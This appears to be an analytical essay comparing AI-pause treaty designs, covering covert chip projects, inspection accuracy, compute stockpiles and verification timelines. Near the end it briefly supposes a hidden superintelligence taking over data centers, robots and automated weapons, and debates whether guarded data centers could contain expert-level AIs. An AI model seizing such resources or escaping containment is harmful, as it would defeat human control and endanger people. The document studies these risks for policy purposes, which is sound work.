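The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would very likely find a hidden project of 500,000 chips even with existing methods. It is more confident that new technology, including privacy-preserving checks on chips and reliable lie detectors, could rule out such a project by 2040. One of the scenario's developers gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of arriving while AI is still at the level of top human experts.

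The modelers acknowledge that their intuitions about covert projects differed and that they remain substantially uncertain. Running a closely supervised "shadow" project during a treaty, with only as many chips as inspectors thought a cheater might have, could improve the estimates by showing what a covert project could do. But it would also mean deliberately developing the AI that the treaty was supposed to delay.

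### Large legal stocks

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make a race much worse if the deal collapsed. Davidson compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city, then building huge wooden structures to study it. Data centers and unused algorithms would pile up during the pause, so once someone removed the limits, AI could improve much faster than if there had never been a pause.

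Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than 15 hours in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion.

The risk that a government will take control of existing chips weakens the pause even if nobody hides any. A government that took control of 5% of a 200-million-chip stock would have 10 million H100e, 20 times as many as the covert project in the scenario. Forethought warns that one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. Governments that feared this would be tempted to break the pause first.

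The scenario's main safeguard is what Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project call mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would put data centers where the other could easily destroy them. The United States, for example, would build some of its data centers in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese bombs. If a government seized its legal chips, the other side could then destroy them almost immediately.

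The threat of an air strike might work well against an open seizure, but the other side would have to notice the seizure, agree on what it means and attack within days. If the seized chips produced a powerful model in a week, the government could copy it elsewhere before the strike. Secret misuse of a small part of a legal data center would be even harder to answer with an air strike.

Inspection accuracy would therefore matter more as the legal stock grew. One reader quotes Plan A as aiming for 99.99% confidence that inspectors had verified 99.9% of the compute. The unverified 0.1% would be 200,000 H100e in a stock of 200 million, equal to 40% of the hidden project's chips, and a million H100e in a stock of a billion.

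An alternative would limit chips and let algorithms improve. A member of the Plan A team considers this version competitive with the published one. It would leave fewer legal chips for a sudden race, and governments may find chips and factories easier to control than ideas. But better algorithms would help a covert project more, and the smaller stock of legal chips would offer less protection against it.

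### Hidden chips in a near-total halt

Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. One proposes destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the most advanced lithography machines. The critic estimates that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, so the end of a deal would no longer cause an immediate race.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would offer little strategic advantage under Plan A but could be important in a near-total halt. By 2040, the hidden project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient, so its chips could do work that once took one to ten million chips. It might then be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had stopped.

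The critic was less worried, arguing that if governments were frightened enough to destroy their own factories, the United States and China might not want to build a covert project, and that few other countries could hide 100,000 chips. The critic also thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find a covert project. Under the simple deterrence condition, a 70% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a government if it would gain at most about 2.3 times as much from success as it would lose if caught.

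They also disagreed about what a hidden superintelligence could do next. In a world with few robots and little compute, it might have to build factories that satellites could see. Under Plan A, there would be large data centers, robots and automated weapons for it to take over. So although the legal stock makes a modest covert project unimportant, it could make a much more capable one more dangerous. The member of the AI Futures Project said it was not obvious which plan would do better.

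The MIRI agreement falls between these plans. It permits monitored chip production and keeps existing chips working, so it would also leave hardware that governments could use in a race if the agreement collapsed. Its research restrictions should mean that governments have fewer new algorithms to run on that hardware. But if governments allowed the stock of chips to grow for decades, Davidson's objection would apply to much of the agreement too.

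### How soon inspectors could be ready

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verification than many critics of treaties, and concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement within years. Developing the technology to check what data centers compute would take five years. If states had begun that work when the study came out in July 2025, the technology would be ready in mid-2030, the year Plan A takes full effect in the scenario.

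Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take only one or two years. The MIRI agreement could start without it, with inspectors staying in the buildings and, if necessary, making owners switch chips off. That would be crude and expensive, but it may be the only option if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is correct. The five years that Harack and colleagues estimate would be much too long for a treaty needed next year, though acceptable for one meant to last until the 2050s.

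Harack and colleagues ask whether one government could check another's compliance, while the scenario models estimate what could happen with the chips that inspectors miss. In Plan A, a regime could verify 99.75% of the world's compute and still miss 500,000 H100e. Harack and colleagues list how certain a verifier needs to be among the political choices that governments have to make. Someone can accept that much leakage if they think those chips would need 30 years to produce superintelligence, but not if they think five years would be enough.

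MIRI's researchers and the AI Futures Project largely agree that a secret race to superintelligence would be dangerous. They disagree more about whether people can safely use AIs at the level of top human experts. The AI Futures Project thinks guarded data centers could contain such AIs, which would make the delay useful for safety research. MIRI's researchers want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, partly because it could help a covert project make up for its lack of scientists.

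They also make different assumptions about how governments will behave. The MIRI agreement depends on governments keeping a costly ban for as long as safety research takes, even as the memory of why they signed it fades. Plan A depends on them continuing to publish valuable research and expose their data centers to attack for about ten years, while AI makes both countries much richer and stronger. If either government expects the other to lose patience, it has a reason to start hiding chips before the deal begins, and the covert-project model gives it a year's head start.
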